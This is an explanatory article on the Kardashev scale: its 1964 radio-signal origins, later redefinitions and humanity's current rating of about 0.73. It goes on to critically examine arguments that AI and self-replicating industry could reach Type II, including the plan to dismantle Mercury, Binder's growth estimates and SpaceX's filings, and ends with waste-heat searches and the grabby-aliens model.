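# The Kardashev scale and its use in arguments about AI-driven cosmic expansion

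## Kardashev's 1964 classification and how it was redefined

The Kardashev scale ranks civilizations by the power they use. Nikolai Kardashev, a Soviet radio astronomer, introduced its three types in 1964. As the scale is usually read today, a Type I civilization commands planetary-scale power, a Type II civilization uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilization uses the output of its galaxy. Other writers later treated the types as stages of progress, and some people who write about artificial intelligence now use those stages to describe how far very capable machines might carry industry beyond Earth. Their scale differs slightly from Kardashev's original, in which Type I was the Earth of 1964. The modern Type I uses about 500 times as much power as Earth did in 2025.

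### The radio problem

In May 1964 Kardashev, then at the Sternberg Astronomical Institute in Moscow, took part in a conference on extraterrestrial civilizations hosted by the Byurakan Astrophysical Observatory in Soviet Armenia. His five-page paper of that year, "Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations", is mostly a calculation of how strong a signal would have to be for the radio astronomers of the day to detect it, according to Space.com's guide *The Kardashev scale*.

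A transmitter that broadcasts equally in all directions spreads its power P over an ever larger sphere, so at distance d an antenna of area A collects P × A / (4πd²). Kardashev converted this received power into an information rate by dividing it by the energy each bit needs to stand out from the noise. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) recounts that he set that energy at 100 kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the noise temperature.

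Suppose that the antenna has an area of 100,000 square meters (Kardashev thought engineers could build one within two decades), that the noise temperature is 10 kelvin, and that the signal has to cross 100,000 light years, roughly the width of the Galaxy. A transmitter of 4 × 10^12 W, Kardashev's estimate of humanity's total power use in 1964, could send one bit every four and a half days. A transmitter with the power of the Sun could send about 260 million bits per second. Kardashev estimated that all human publications contained about 10^14 bits. The stronger transmitter could send them all in under a week, while the weaker one would need more than a trillion years.

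That gap is what the classification was for. Ćirković (2016), in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, reprints the original definitions, here with the powers converted to watts:

- Type I: "technological level close to the level presently attained on the earth", about 4 × 10^12 W.
- Type II: "a civilization capable of harnessing the energy radiated by its own star", about 4 × 10^26 W.
- Type III: a society that commands energy "on the scale of its own galaxy", about 4 × 10^37 W, or 100 billion Suns.

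Type II and III civilizations would have enough power to broadcast to everyone, while a Type I civilization could in practice only listen. Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, thinks later readers have mostly forgotten this distinction.

Kardashev's example of Type II was a "Dyson sphere", named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who proposed in 1960 that a civilization might surround its star with structures to catch the light. The workable version is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors in orbit, rather than the solid shell the name suggests. *Qualitative classification of extraterrestrial civilizations* (Ivanov et al., 2020) compares the collectors to space habitats and notes that there must be enough of them to cover nearly the whole star. After the civilization uses the energy, it leaves the swarm as waste heat, which astronomers can look for as infrared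 light.

The conclusion about who can transmit assumes that the sender broadcasts in every direction and uses radio. Robert Gray, a researcher in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) who revised the scale in 2020, calculated that reaching a 100-meter antenna anywhere within 1,000 light years takes about 10^15 W. He found that a narrow beam between two 300-meter antennas covers the same distance with 10^7 W, which is well within humanity's capability. *The Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (2023), a history of the field, notes that Kardashev imagined civilizations vastly more powerful than ours but still assumed that radio would be their best means of communication. The physicist Charles Townes remarked in 1983 that SETI might have gone quite differently if lasers had come before vacuum tubes.

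A galactic broadcast doesn't need the full power of a star either. Gray estimates that reaching a 100-meter antenna 50,000 light years away would take about 10^18 W, some 400 million times less than the Sun's output. The radio problem therefore explains why Kardashev sorted civilizations by power, but it doesn't require the boundaries he chose. Ivanov, interviewed for the Space.com guide, suspects that Kardashev chose a star and a galaxy largely because people can picture them.

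### The 1% projection and the record since

Powers of 10^26 W and more may look fantastic, and Kardashev answered the worry with a growth sum. He assumed that a civilization's power use rises by 1% a year. After t years at a growth rate r, an initial power P₀ has become P₀(1 + r)^t, so the time needed to reach a power P is

t = ln(P / P₀) / ln(1 + r).

If power use grows 1% a year, it takes about 3,240 years to rise from 4 × 10^12 W to the Type II level of 4 × 10^26 W, a factor of 10^14 (ln 10^14 / ln 1.01 = 32.2 / 0.00995). Kardashev gave the figure as 3,200 years. Reaching Type III, a factor of 10^25, takes about 5,800 years. The times are short because a factor of 10^14 is only about 47 doublings, and at 1% a year each doubling takes about 70 years.

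The dates depend heavily on the growth rate. In a chapter for a Soviet collection of 1969, translated as Kaplan's *Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1971), Kardashev used 4% instead of 1%. At that rate, humanity's power use would overtake all the sunlight reaching Earth in 240 years, the Sun's output in 800 and the Galaxy's in 1,500. He did not offer these as forecasts. He called exponential growth a "transient phase", since even a civilization spreading at the speed of light could not keep it up, and guessed that humanity had about 1,000 years of it left. That guess is hard to reconcile with the 1964 projection, because a thousand years of growth at 1% would multiply power use by about 21,000, which is too little to raise humanity's 1964 level to that of the sunlight reaching Earth. Humanity would need a rate of something like 4% to reach Type II before the exponential phase ended.

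The table gives Gray's figures for past power use. The last row comes from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). The right-hand column gives the Kardashev index K, a decimal version of the scale on which the modern Type I is 1.0 and each increase of 1 means ten billion times as much power.

| Year | Average power (W) | K |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 6.4 × 10^11 | 0.58 |
| 1900 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 0.61 |
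| 1965 | 4.9 × 10^12 | 0.67 |
| 2000 | 1.3 × 10^13 | 0.71 |
| 2015 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 0.72 |
| 2025 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 0.73 |

If world power use had grown by 1% a year from Kardashev's 1964 figure of 4 × 10^12 W, it would have reached 7.3 × 10^12 W in 2025. Actual use was more than two and a half times that. The Energy Institute reports a six-fold rise in demand over the past 75 years, which works out at about 2.4% a year. Growth was slower between 2015 and 2025, at 1.4% a year.

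In *Kardashev's Conundrum*, Gurovich (2026) formally tested the projection against 60 annual figures, from 1965 to 2024. The 1% curve fitted badly. When the growth rate was instead estimated from the data, the best exponential curve grew at 2.01% a year. There was no statistical reason to prefer it to a straight line adding 2.44 × 10^11 W every year, since the standard score for comparing the two differed by 5.5, with a standard error of about 18. The exponential curve reaches the Sun's output around the year 3550, but the straight line takes 1.6 × 10^15 years, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe.

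Gurovich rules out the exponential branch on physical grounds, mainly waste heat, and concludes that Type II is out of reach on any realistic path. The statistics alone don't support that conclusion. In places he calls the observed growth "sub-exponential", although his own comparison doesn't settle whether it is. He also concedes that the record covers one civilization, that neighboring years are not independent (so the true uncertainty about the 2.01% is wider than his ±0.03), and that a new technology or a move off the planet could change the trend. Power use rose about fourfold over those six decades. Type II is a further factor of 20 trillion away, and we can learn little about growth on that scale from any curve fitted to a fourfold rise. The failure of the 1% figure does little to weaken Kardashev's argument, because he had picked a cautious rate and a faster one brings his dates closer.

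### How Type I moved

The astronomer Carl Sagan made the first revision in *The Cosmic Connection* (1973). He thought the steps between the types were too coarse and proposed decimals. In the passage Nielsen quotes, a Type 1.0 civilization uses 10^16 W "for interstellar communication", a Type 1.1 civilization uses 10^17 W, and so on. Sagan rated our own civilization "something like Type 0.7". To use decimals, he switched from Roman to Arabic numerals, which also allowed for a Type 0.

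Sagan described neighboring types as about a factor of ten billion apart. In Kardashev's own numbers, however, Types I and II are a factor of 10^14 apart. Equal steps of ten billion require raising the Type I threshold to 10^16 W, 2,500 times Kardashev's value, and Sagan gave no reason for choosing that figure. Under the new threshold, Earth no longer qualified as Type I, even though civilization used more energy in 1973 than in 1964.

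Taken literally, the words about communication would put Earth far below 0.7, because almost none of our power goes into signals to other stars. But 0.7 corresponds to 10^13 W, Sagan's figure for all the power humanity used at the time. He seems to have meant the power a civilization could put into a broadcast if it chose to. Later users of the scale dropped the reference to communication and counted total power.

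Sagan also used letters to rate what a civilization knows, with A for 10^6 bits of stored information, B for 10^7, and so on up the alphabet. Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021) likens 10^6 bits to the contents of a single book. Sagan estimated that humanity had stored 10^14 or 10^15 bits and called it Type H, although by his own rule H is 10^13. The letters never caught on as the numbers did, and they don't allow intermediate values, a problem the decimals had just solved for the numbered types.

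The reading of Type I as a planet's whole supply of sunlight is even more recent. Gurses notes that the earliest instance Gray could find is from 1994, when Guillermo Lemarchand described Type I as both close to contemporary civilization and having an energy capability equal to the sunlight reaching Earth. But Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 W, roughly 9,000 times what humanity uses. Later authors kept only the sunlight definition. Carrigan (2010), in *Starry Messages*, gives Type I as 2 × 10^17 W and mentions Kardashev's figure in brackets. The physicist Michio Kaku added control of the weather, volcanoes and earthquakes, none of which is in the 1964 paper.

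The engineer Robert Zubrin used a looser definition, counting a civilization as Type I once it had "achieved full mastery of all its planet's resources". Wright and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II*, adopt this wording for their search and judge that humanity has nearly reached Type I. Depending on the source, then, humanity is past Type I, close to it, or short of it by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

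A reader who commented on Nielsen's essay thought it pedantic to distinguish between the definitions, given that the types are many orders of magnitude apart. That is fair for the upper types. Sagan's spacing shifts Type II by a factor of four and Type III by a factor of 40, and neither shift changes what an astronomer would look for. For Type I, however, the shift determines whether humanity already qualifies.

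The equation that most people now use has its own odd history. It reads

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10,

with P in watts, and authors routinely credit it to Sagan. Gray went through *The Cosmic Connection* and found no equation in it. The oldest version he could trace was in an online encyclopedia entry of November 2004, more than 30 years after the book. Variants have crept in as well. Wright and colleagues measure power in units of 10 megawatts where the formula needs single megawatts, a slip that would turn Type 1.0 into 0.9.

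Gray's 2020 revision explicitly adopted the equation, fixed Types 1, 2 and 3 at 10^16, 10^26 and 10^36 W, and added a type at each end. Type 0, at 10^6 W, represents the biological level; a blue whale exerting itself reaches nearly half that power. Type 4, at 10^46 W, represents the observable universe and is within a factor of about 100 of its estimated light output. On this version of the scale, Kardashev's own three powers become 0.66, 2.06 and 3.16. The main advantage is that each type is now a fixed number of watts, whereas Kardashev had defined Type II by a civilization's "own star", which could be a red dwarf or a supergiant. The drawback is that the round numbers no longer match specific physical sources. The Sun is a little above Type 2, and the sunlight falling on Earth rates 1.12.

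### Humanity's place on the modern scale

The Energy Institute puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at 600.3 exajoules, or 6.003 × 10^20 joules. A year has about 3.156 × 10^7 seconds, so the average power was 1.9 × 10^13 W. The base-10 logarithm of that number is 13.28. Subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives a K of 0.73.

*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the signs of technology that astronomers might look for, reports that published values of K range from 0.55 to 0.76, depending on how authors define it. The review's chart has an upper line that includes the agricultural burning of biomass, whereas the Energy Institute counts only commercially traded fuels. Differences in accounting barely change K, however. Gurovich uses a series that is about 7% higher for 2024, which changes K by 0.003.

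The same insensitivity makes 0.73 easy to misread. Humanity uses about 0.2% of the power required for the modern Type I, not 73%. The threshold is 10^16 W, which is 526 times what the world used in 2025. If power use kept growing at the past decade's 1.4% a year, it would reach Type I in about 450 years and the output of the Sun in about 2,200.

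## How AI is supposed to take a civilization to Type II

Writers who expect AI to take humanity to Type II within decades use the same arithmetic as the 2,200-year projection but assume a far higher growth rate, because human labor would not limit machines that can do all the work of building more machines. The earliest of these writers thought a civilization would use so much power for computing, and they cared more about that use than about the growth rate.

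### A star's worth of computing

In the 1990s some futurists imagined a "Jupiter brain", a single computer the size of a planet. Bradbury (1999) objected in a mailing-list post, *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, that such an object would melt if it used the whole output of a star, and that a solid one would waste most of its energy pumping coolant. He proposed a Dyson swarm of computers arranged in nested shells, which he named a Matrioshka brain after the Russian dolls. The innermost shell runs at a high temperature on direct sunlight. Each shell farther out runs on the waste heat of the one inside it, using materials suited to the lower temperature. Bradbury thought a single shell might use about 30% of the star's energy and a nested set 80% to 90%.

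Dividing a star's output by the energy each operation takes gives an estimate of a Matrioshka brain's computing power. At 10^26 W and 10^-16 J per operation, that is 10^42 operations per second. Bradbury put the capacity at between a thousand trillion and ten thousand trillion times that of all human minds together. He doesn't mention Kardashev in the post, but a civilization that built a Matrioshka brain would be Type II by definition.

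The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the figure of 10^42 operations per second per star in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), an essay about what is lost by delaying the settlement of space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains 10^13 stars, which gives 10^55 operations per second. If one human brain takes 10^17 operations per second, that is enough to run 10^38 simulated people at once. If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay loses about 10^38 potential lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. If simulations don't count as people, but ten billion biological humans could live around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

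Bostrom argues that a utilitarian who counts all possible future lives should put safety far ahead of the speed of technological development. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays we could cause or prevent last years or decades. A catastrophe that ends humanity loses everything. If the resources last a billion years, 1% of them is worth ten million years of use, so cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point justifies a delay of that length. Bostrom grants that someone who cares only about people who already exist has to weigh speed against safety, because those people will die of old age if progress is slow. His argument depends only on how much is at stake, not on Type II arriving soon, and he never mentions the Kardashev scale.

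In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil projects that our civilization will reach Type II by the twenty-second century. He describes Type II much as Kardashev did, as harnessing a star's power for communication. From 2005, power use would have had to double about every two years to reach that level by 2100, or every four and a half years to reach it by 2200. World power use rose by only about half between 2000 and 2025. Kurzweil based his projection on the growth of computing, which did double that quickly for decades. But it did so largely because each operation took less and less energy, so growth in computing is poor evidence about growth in power use.

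### Taking Mercury apart

Kurzweil gives a date but no construction plan. Armstrong and Sandberg, who worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, supplied one in *Eternity in six hours* (2013). The paper is mainly about sending probes to other galaxies, using power from a Dyson swarm. The plan's details are in the preprint; the published version cuts them to a paragraph.

Armstrong and Sandberg start by assuming that people will eventually be able to do, under their own control, anything that happens in nature. Because nature already contains cells that copy themselves and brains that think, they treat self-replicating machines and AI as plausible "over the next few millennia". They also assume that any task that can be performed can be automated. If both assumptions hold, the size of a job is no obstacle in itself, given enough time and energy, and equipment that can build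 more equipment.

Mercury supplies the material. It has a mass of 3.3 × 10^23 kg, much of it iron. Half of that, spread over a sphere with the radius of Mercury's orbit, comes to 3.92 kg per square meter, equivalent to iron half a millimeter thick. That is ample for thin mirrors that focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 J, which the Sun puts out in about 80 minutes. At the start, however, the builders can catch almost none of it, so they must use the first collectors to power the making of more. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

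- The builders start with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the solar energy reaching the collectors arrives at Mercury in usable form.
- A tenth of that usable energy propels material into space. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and processing, or is lost.
- It takes five years to turn material into collectors and put them in orbit.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable.

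A rough calculation shows how the loop works. Sunlight at Mercury's distance averages about 9,000 W per square meter, so the first square kilometer of collectors receives 9 GW. It yields 3 GW of power, of which 300 MW goes into lifting material off the planet. Each kilogram takes about 9 MJ to escape Mercury's gravity, so 300 MW lifts 33 kg a second. Five years of lifting provides enough usable material for about 670 square kilometers of collectors. If all of it enters service together, each five-year round multiplies the collecting area several hundredfold, and six rounds are enough to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass removed in the last four years.

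Going from one square kilometer to the full sphere takes about 55 doublings, so their timetable requires one doubling every seven months. They argue that the details hardly matter as long as the loop closes. That is true of the starting point, since with a hundredth of the initial panels the builders would finish less than four years later. The processing time matters more. If it were 50 years instead of five, the same rough calculation would give about two centuries. They also give no date for when the machines will exist, which is when the timetable starts.

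Sandberg returned to the question in a blog page, *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, where he gives the Mercury estimate as about 40 years. He shows there that production at a constant rate would be far too slow. A present-day solar factory making two million square meters of cells a year would need 140 million billion years to surround the Sun, and a million such factories would need 140 billion. Self-replicating collectors would be much faster. If each square meter takes 40 megajoules to make and yields 300 W, it collects enough energy to make another in 37 hours. At that rate, if nothing else slows the process, a few hundred square meters grow into a full swarm in 78 days. Sandberg also says that the swarm would take 250 years at the 2% growth typical of human economies, but this is a mistake, since growth at that rate from his starting area would take about 2,400 years.

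Heat is a more serious problem than any of these adjustments, and thequantummilkman criticizes this part of the plan in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. By the plan's own figures, lifting most of Mercury in four years takes about 1.4 × 10^22 W, and nine times as much energy goes into everything else. If all of that other energy ended up as heat at the planet, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 kelvin to radiate it away, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Keeping the ground below 1,000 kelvin would stretch the work to more than 100,000 years. Doing much of the processing in orbit would help, and Sandberg suggests boiling the planet into space and catching the dust as it condenses. Either may be possible, but the 31-year estimate assumes a simpler mining operation. Using asteroids would avoid much of the problem, though they hold far less material than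 Mercury.

### How fast could industry double?

Getting from today's power use to the Sun's output takes about 44 doublings. That would take some 3,100 years at Kardashev's growth rate of 1% a year, or 44 years if capacity doubled every year. AI could make faster growth possible by removing the need for human workers, whose numbers grow slowly, though it wouldn't increase the Sun's output or reduce the energy needed to lift material off Mercury.

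Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has tried to estimate how fast an economy run by robots and AI could grow. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) starts from official US tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, such as the ore, coal and electricity used to make steel. Binder adds how much equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out, then assumes that robots or AI replace every worker and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. This gives the fastest rate at which the existing stock of factories could reproduce itself, a quantity named after John von Neumann. Binder summarizes the result in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), writing that output could double roughly every year.

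The estimate's great strength is that it relies on production methods that already exist. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and for the best recipe from any period since 1947, and his central estimate speeds up to one doubling every four to eight months. That range includes the seven months implied by the Mercury plan, although the two calculations have almost nothing in common.

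| Growth in power use | Time per doubling | Time to the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year (Kardashev, 1964) | 70 years | 3,100 years |
| 1.4% a year (actual, 2015–2025) | 50 years | 2,200 years |
| 10% a year | 7 years | 320 years |
| Binder, existing methods | 1 year | 44 years |
| Binder, faster methods | 4–8 months | 15–29 years |

For the lower rows to come true, AI and robots would have to do practically all physical work, including repairs and construction, at negligible cost. Factory owners would also have to reinvest nearly everything in more factories. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, which introduces the research group's interview with Binder, reports that he expects roughly annual doubling even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. It also reports his view that competition would make restraint unstable, because a country that chose to grow slowly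 would fall behind its rivals in hard power. The claim about competition is political and can't be tested with input-output tables.

No economy can grow faster than its slowest essential sector can replace itself. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that with current technology this sector is energy production. In the discussion of the work, one commenter argued that four hours of battery storage is far too little for reliable solar power. A passage claiming that oil supplies rule out an economy ten times today's size also drew the objection that companies already make oil from coal and gas, though on a small scale.

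These arguments concern the first three or four doublings. After about 13, humanity would be using as much power as Earth receives from the Sun, and the heat would have made the planet uninhabitable well before that. The other 31 or so have to happen in space, where nobody has yet built a factory and where US industrial statistics are of little use for predicting growth. Binder's work makes a burst of very fast growth on Earth plausible once machines can replace workers, but the case for reaching Type II also needs evidence that a self-replicating industry can run on the Moon, Mercury or the asteroids.

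### SpaceX adopts Type II as a goal

In 2026 the scale moved from speculative essays into corporate documents. On January 30 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million satellites as orbital data centers, and described them as a first step toward a "Kardashev II-level civilization". Musk repeated the phrase three days later in a memo announcing that SpaceX had acquired his AI company, xAI. He wrote that launching a million tons of satellites a year would add 100 GW of AI computing annually. He added that factories on the Moon and an electromagnetic launcher, or mass driver, could eventually raise that to between 500 and 1,000 TW a year.

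The goal then appeared in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1 ahead of a planned sale of shares. The glossary has an entry for "Kardashev Type II", and in the summary the company says it believes humanity's next step is a "perpetually expanding spacefaring civilization" that will ultimately reach Type II.

The company's case starts from electricity. US generation grew by only 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, while demand from data centers is climbing much faster. In a suitable orbit the Sun shines almost without interruption, and SpaceX reckons that a solar panel there collects more than five times as much energy as one on the ground. It already builds satellites in large numbers and operates about 9,600 of them, and since 2023 it has launched more than 80% of the mass that the world sends to orbit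 each year. (The prospectus also states that the Sun contains 99.8% of the solar system's energy. That is roughly its share of the solar system's mass.)

The satellite plan should be judged on cost as a way to power data centers, but it falls far short as a route to Type II. It would add 100 GW a year, about 0.5% of the power humanity uses now. Even at 1,000 TW a year, the top of Musk's range for the Moon, reaching a millionth of the Sun's output would take 380,000 years, assuming the rate stayed constant and the satellites lasted forever. If each satellite worked for ten years, the fleet would level off at 10^16 W, the modern threshold for Type I.

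Sandberg's solar factories fail for the same reason. If annual deployment instead started at 100 GW and doubled every year, total capacity would pass the Sun's output in 52 years. So reaching Type II depends on factories in space that build more factories, and very little on how many rockets SpaceX can launch from Earth.

Even the first stage of the plan calls for putting about 1 million metric tons into orbit every year, roughly 135 times the total SpaceX had launched in its entire history by the end of March 2026 (about 7,400 tons). If each Starship, the company's new reusable rocket, carries 100 tons, that means 10,000 launches a year, or one every 53 minutes.

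In 2025, Google engineers studying orbital data centers under the name Project Suncatcher estimated that launch costs must fall to about $200 per kilogram before such centers could compete with the energy costs of those on the ground. SpaceX aims for Starship to cut launch costs by at least 99% from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, to $185 or less. Orbital data centers could therefore compete on price only if Starship meets that target almost in full. The Google team also listed cooling, fast links to the ground and reliability in orbit as unsolved problems.

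Cooling is hard because a satellite in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. SpaceX wants more than 100 kW of computing from each metric ton of satellite. At 60 °C, a two-sided radiator for 100 kW needs an area of about 70 square meters, and solar panels with 25% efficiency need about 290 more. The radiator, panels, computers, frame and engines must together weigh less than a ton, which allows under 3 kg per square meter of radiator and panel. This is physically possible, but it leaves little mass for shielding the chips against radiation.

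SpaceX tells investors that it has "already solved the hardest part" of developing these satellites, but in the same prospectus's risk factors it warns that orbital computing and a lunar economy involve technologies that are unproven or "do not exist", and may never be commercially viable. It also warns that the timeline for reaching 100 GW a year may be impossible to determine. Companies selling shares have legal reasons to list everything that could go wrong, so the warnings don't prove that SpaceX privately doubts the plan, but they do describe its state accurately. Starship had made 12 test flights by the end of May 2026, and SpaceX expected it to begin delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of the year. The company expects to deploy the first AI satellites "as early as 2028", so in December 2026 they were still at least a year away on its own schedule. The prospectus lists manufacturing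 on the Moon, which the climb to Type II would need, among industries that do not exist today.

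## Expansion beyond one star: galaxy searches and grabby aliens

A civilization that already uses all the light of its star can grow further only by reaching other stars, and it can't travel to them faster than light. At Kardashev's growth rate of 1% a year, a civilization would go from Type II to Type III in about 2,550 years. But light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, so no civilization can keep to that schedule, however quickly its machines can build more machines.

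The speed of light limits growth long before a civilization reaches Type III. If a civilization spreads in all directions at the speed of light for t years, the volume it has reached is proportional to t³ and grows at a rate of 3/t a year, which is 1% after 300 years and 0.1% after 3,000. Power use can grow faster than the volume for a while, as the civilization develops stars it has already reached, but in the long run it can grow no faster than the volume. Power use around each new star can still double in months or years, but the civilization's total cannot keep doubling that fast.

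Real ships would also be slower than light. *The Search for Technosignatures* gives the usual estimate for exploring the Galaxy's disk at modest speeds as 50 million to one billion years. That is at least 20,000 times as long as Kardashev's calculation allows, but short compared with the Galaxy's age of about 13 billion years. The astronomer Michael Hart argued in 1975 that we must be alone in the Galaxy, because anyone who had set out long ago would be here by now. The puzzle of why nobody has arrived is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

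### Reaching other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg extended the puzzle to other galaxies. Their plan to dismantle Mercury was meant to power a very large number of launches. Fixed launchers near the Sun would accelerate the probes, so each probe would carry only the fuel it needed to stop. Its payload would be a 30-gram self-replicating machine, including the AI to run it. They chose that mass by analogy with seeds, since a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak. On arrival, the machine would mine an asteroid, build a new swarm and send probes to the other stars of its galaxy.

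| Fuel for stopping | Mass at launch | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30 g payload | Launch time, 500 t payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 t | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 t | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launch times assume that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into usable power and that the launchers lose half of it. The last column uses the mass of a self-replicating probe that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980. The energy needed is proportional to the payload's mass, so the "six hours" of the paper's title depends on the 30-gram guess, but even the 11,400 years for Freitas's probe is very short on a cosmic timescale.

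Dust is a bigger threat to the plan. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe. The number of probes needed for one to arrive rises exponentially with the density of such grains. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the farthest galaxies need about 31 probes each. By the same formula, ten times as much dust would raise that number to about 700 trillion. They concede that travel beyond our immediate group of galaxies would then be problematic.

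They also ran the calculation backward, to count the galaxies from which probes could already have reached us. The count is 2.6 million galaxies for probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million for probes that left five billion years ago at 99% of light speed. If travel between galaxies is feasible, any explanation for the absence of alien probes has to cover millions of galaxies, so it no longer helps to suppose that other intelligent life is common but happens to be absent from the Milky Way.

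### Looking for waste heat

A Type III civilization should be conspicuous even if it never comes here. Wright and colleagues, in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II*, treat it as a large number of Type II civilizations whose waste heat adds up. If these civilizations capture 15% of the light of stars at 4,000 kelvin and release it as heat at 255 kelvin, the galaxy's visible light dims by 15%, which is hard to notice, but its mid-infrared brightness rises about 600-fold. An earlier search by the physicist James Annis looked for the dimming and could detect only galaxies that had lost more than three quarters of their starlight.

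In the third paper of the series (2015), Roger Griffith, Wright and colleagues searched for waste heat with WISE, a NASA infrared telescope that surveyed the whole sky. They covered the roughly 100,000 galaxies that WISE could resolve as more than points, a thousand times as many as Annis had. After removing artifacts by eye, they estimated how much of each galaxy's starlight a civilization would have to reprocess to produce the infrared glow. The estimate was above 50% for fifty galaxies and above 85% for none. The fifty appear to be natural, although the team had not rigorously checked each one. The method would overstate any alien contribution because it counts all the excess infrared as waste heat, including the glow of ordinary dust.

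Finding none among 100,000 suggests, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about one galaxy in 33,000 is above the 85% mark. The survey constrains partial use much less. A civilization running on 1% of the Milky Way's starlight would use the output of a billion Suns and rate 2.96 on the modern scale, but the survey would have missed it. A civilization that left the starlight alone and used another energy source could generate up to 5.7 times its galaxy's stellar output without exceeding the survey's limits.

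Griffith and colleagues argue that nearly full galaxies matter most because, if Hart is right, a galaxy would go from its first Type II civilization to a Type III quickly compared with its lifetime. Most galaxies should then be either empty of spacefarers or full of them. If so, the survey is good evidence that spacefaring civilizations that harvest most of their starlight are rare. It isn't evidence against civilizations that spread widely but use little power.

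Searches for single Dyson swarms have produced candidates but no discoveries. In *Starry Messages*, Carrigan reported that his search with an older infrared satellite found at most a few "lackluster" candidates in a region containing a million Sun-like stars. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) began with about 5 million stars within 1,000 light years and kept the 320,000 that WISE had detected at both of its longest wavelengths. They compared these with 220,745 models of stars whose swarms captured roughly a tenth or more of the light and glowed at 100 to 700 kelvin. About 11,000 stars fitted well. They then used a neural network to remove stars in dusty nebulae, and further checks, including a final inspection by eye, left seven candidates.

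All seven are red dwarfs, small cool stars around which astronomers have rarely found warm dust. But astronomers can't distinguish a swarm from dust using brightness measurements, because a thin dust disk that absorbs the same share of starlight produces the same spectrum in the models. WISE also blurs together anything within several arcseconds, so a dusty galaxy far behind a star can look like heat from the star. A search that keeps only seven of 5 million stars is bound to favor such coincidences.

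Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, followed up the seven stars and three similar ones that had narrowly failed the cut. They took spectra of five of the ten and found none of the signs of youth that usually accompany a thick dust disk. The James Webb Space Telescope has shown very red background galaxies overlapping two of the stars. The others still have no clear explanation. Given what Webb has already found, background galaxies or unusual dust are much more likely than engineering, and sharper infrared images could settle the question. Even a real swarm around one of these faint stars would rate only about 1.8 on the Kardashev scale if it captured the 7% to 17% of starlight that the fits imply.

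### From an empty sky to grabby aliens

A civilization that spreads between galaxies would cover a growing region of the sky, so the absence of such regions is evidence about how often expansion begins and how fast it proceeds. The physicist S. Jay Olson began using this evidence in 2015, in a series of papers on what he called aggressively expanding civilizations. He inferred their speed from our not seeing them, and their frequency by assuming that humanity arose at a typical time for such civilizations to arise. He also needed a fairly complex function for how their birth rate changes over cosmic time.

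*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) replaced that function with a simple power law. In its three-parameter model, "grabby" civilizations all expand at the same constant speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and last until others displace them. No civilization like ours can arise inside their territory.

The power n comes from an idea the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. If life must pass through n steps in order, each so unlikely that it would normally take much longer than a planet lasts, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. On the few planets where life completes every step, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, with about the same amount of time left after the last one.

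The number of steps can be estimated from two gaps in Earth's timeline. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after the planet became habitable, and about 1.1 billion years remain before complex life can no longer survive here. If the steps divide a window of 5.4 billion years into equal gaps, the first figure implies 12.5 steps and the second implies 3.9. After some corrections for applying the law to whole galaxies, Hanson and colleagues use n = 6 as a cautious middle value and 3 to 12 as a plausible range.

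The second parameter is a timescale that sets how often grabby civilizations appear. The estimate comes from treating today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin.

The last parameter is the speed of expansion. Suppose a civilization sets out from a billion light years away at half the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its light would reach us a billion years before its ships did, and we could see its territory growing during that time. At 90% of light speed, that interval would be only about 110 million years. Since we see no such territory, speeds below about a third of light speed fit badly, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that the true speed is over half that of light. This estimate fails if the changes these civilizations make are too subtle for us to have noticed, but astronomers might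 then find faint circular borders in the sky.

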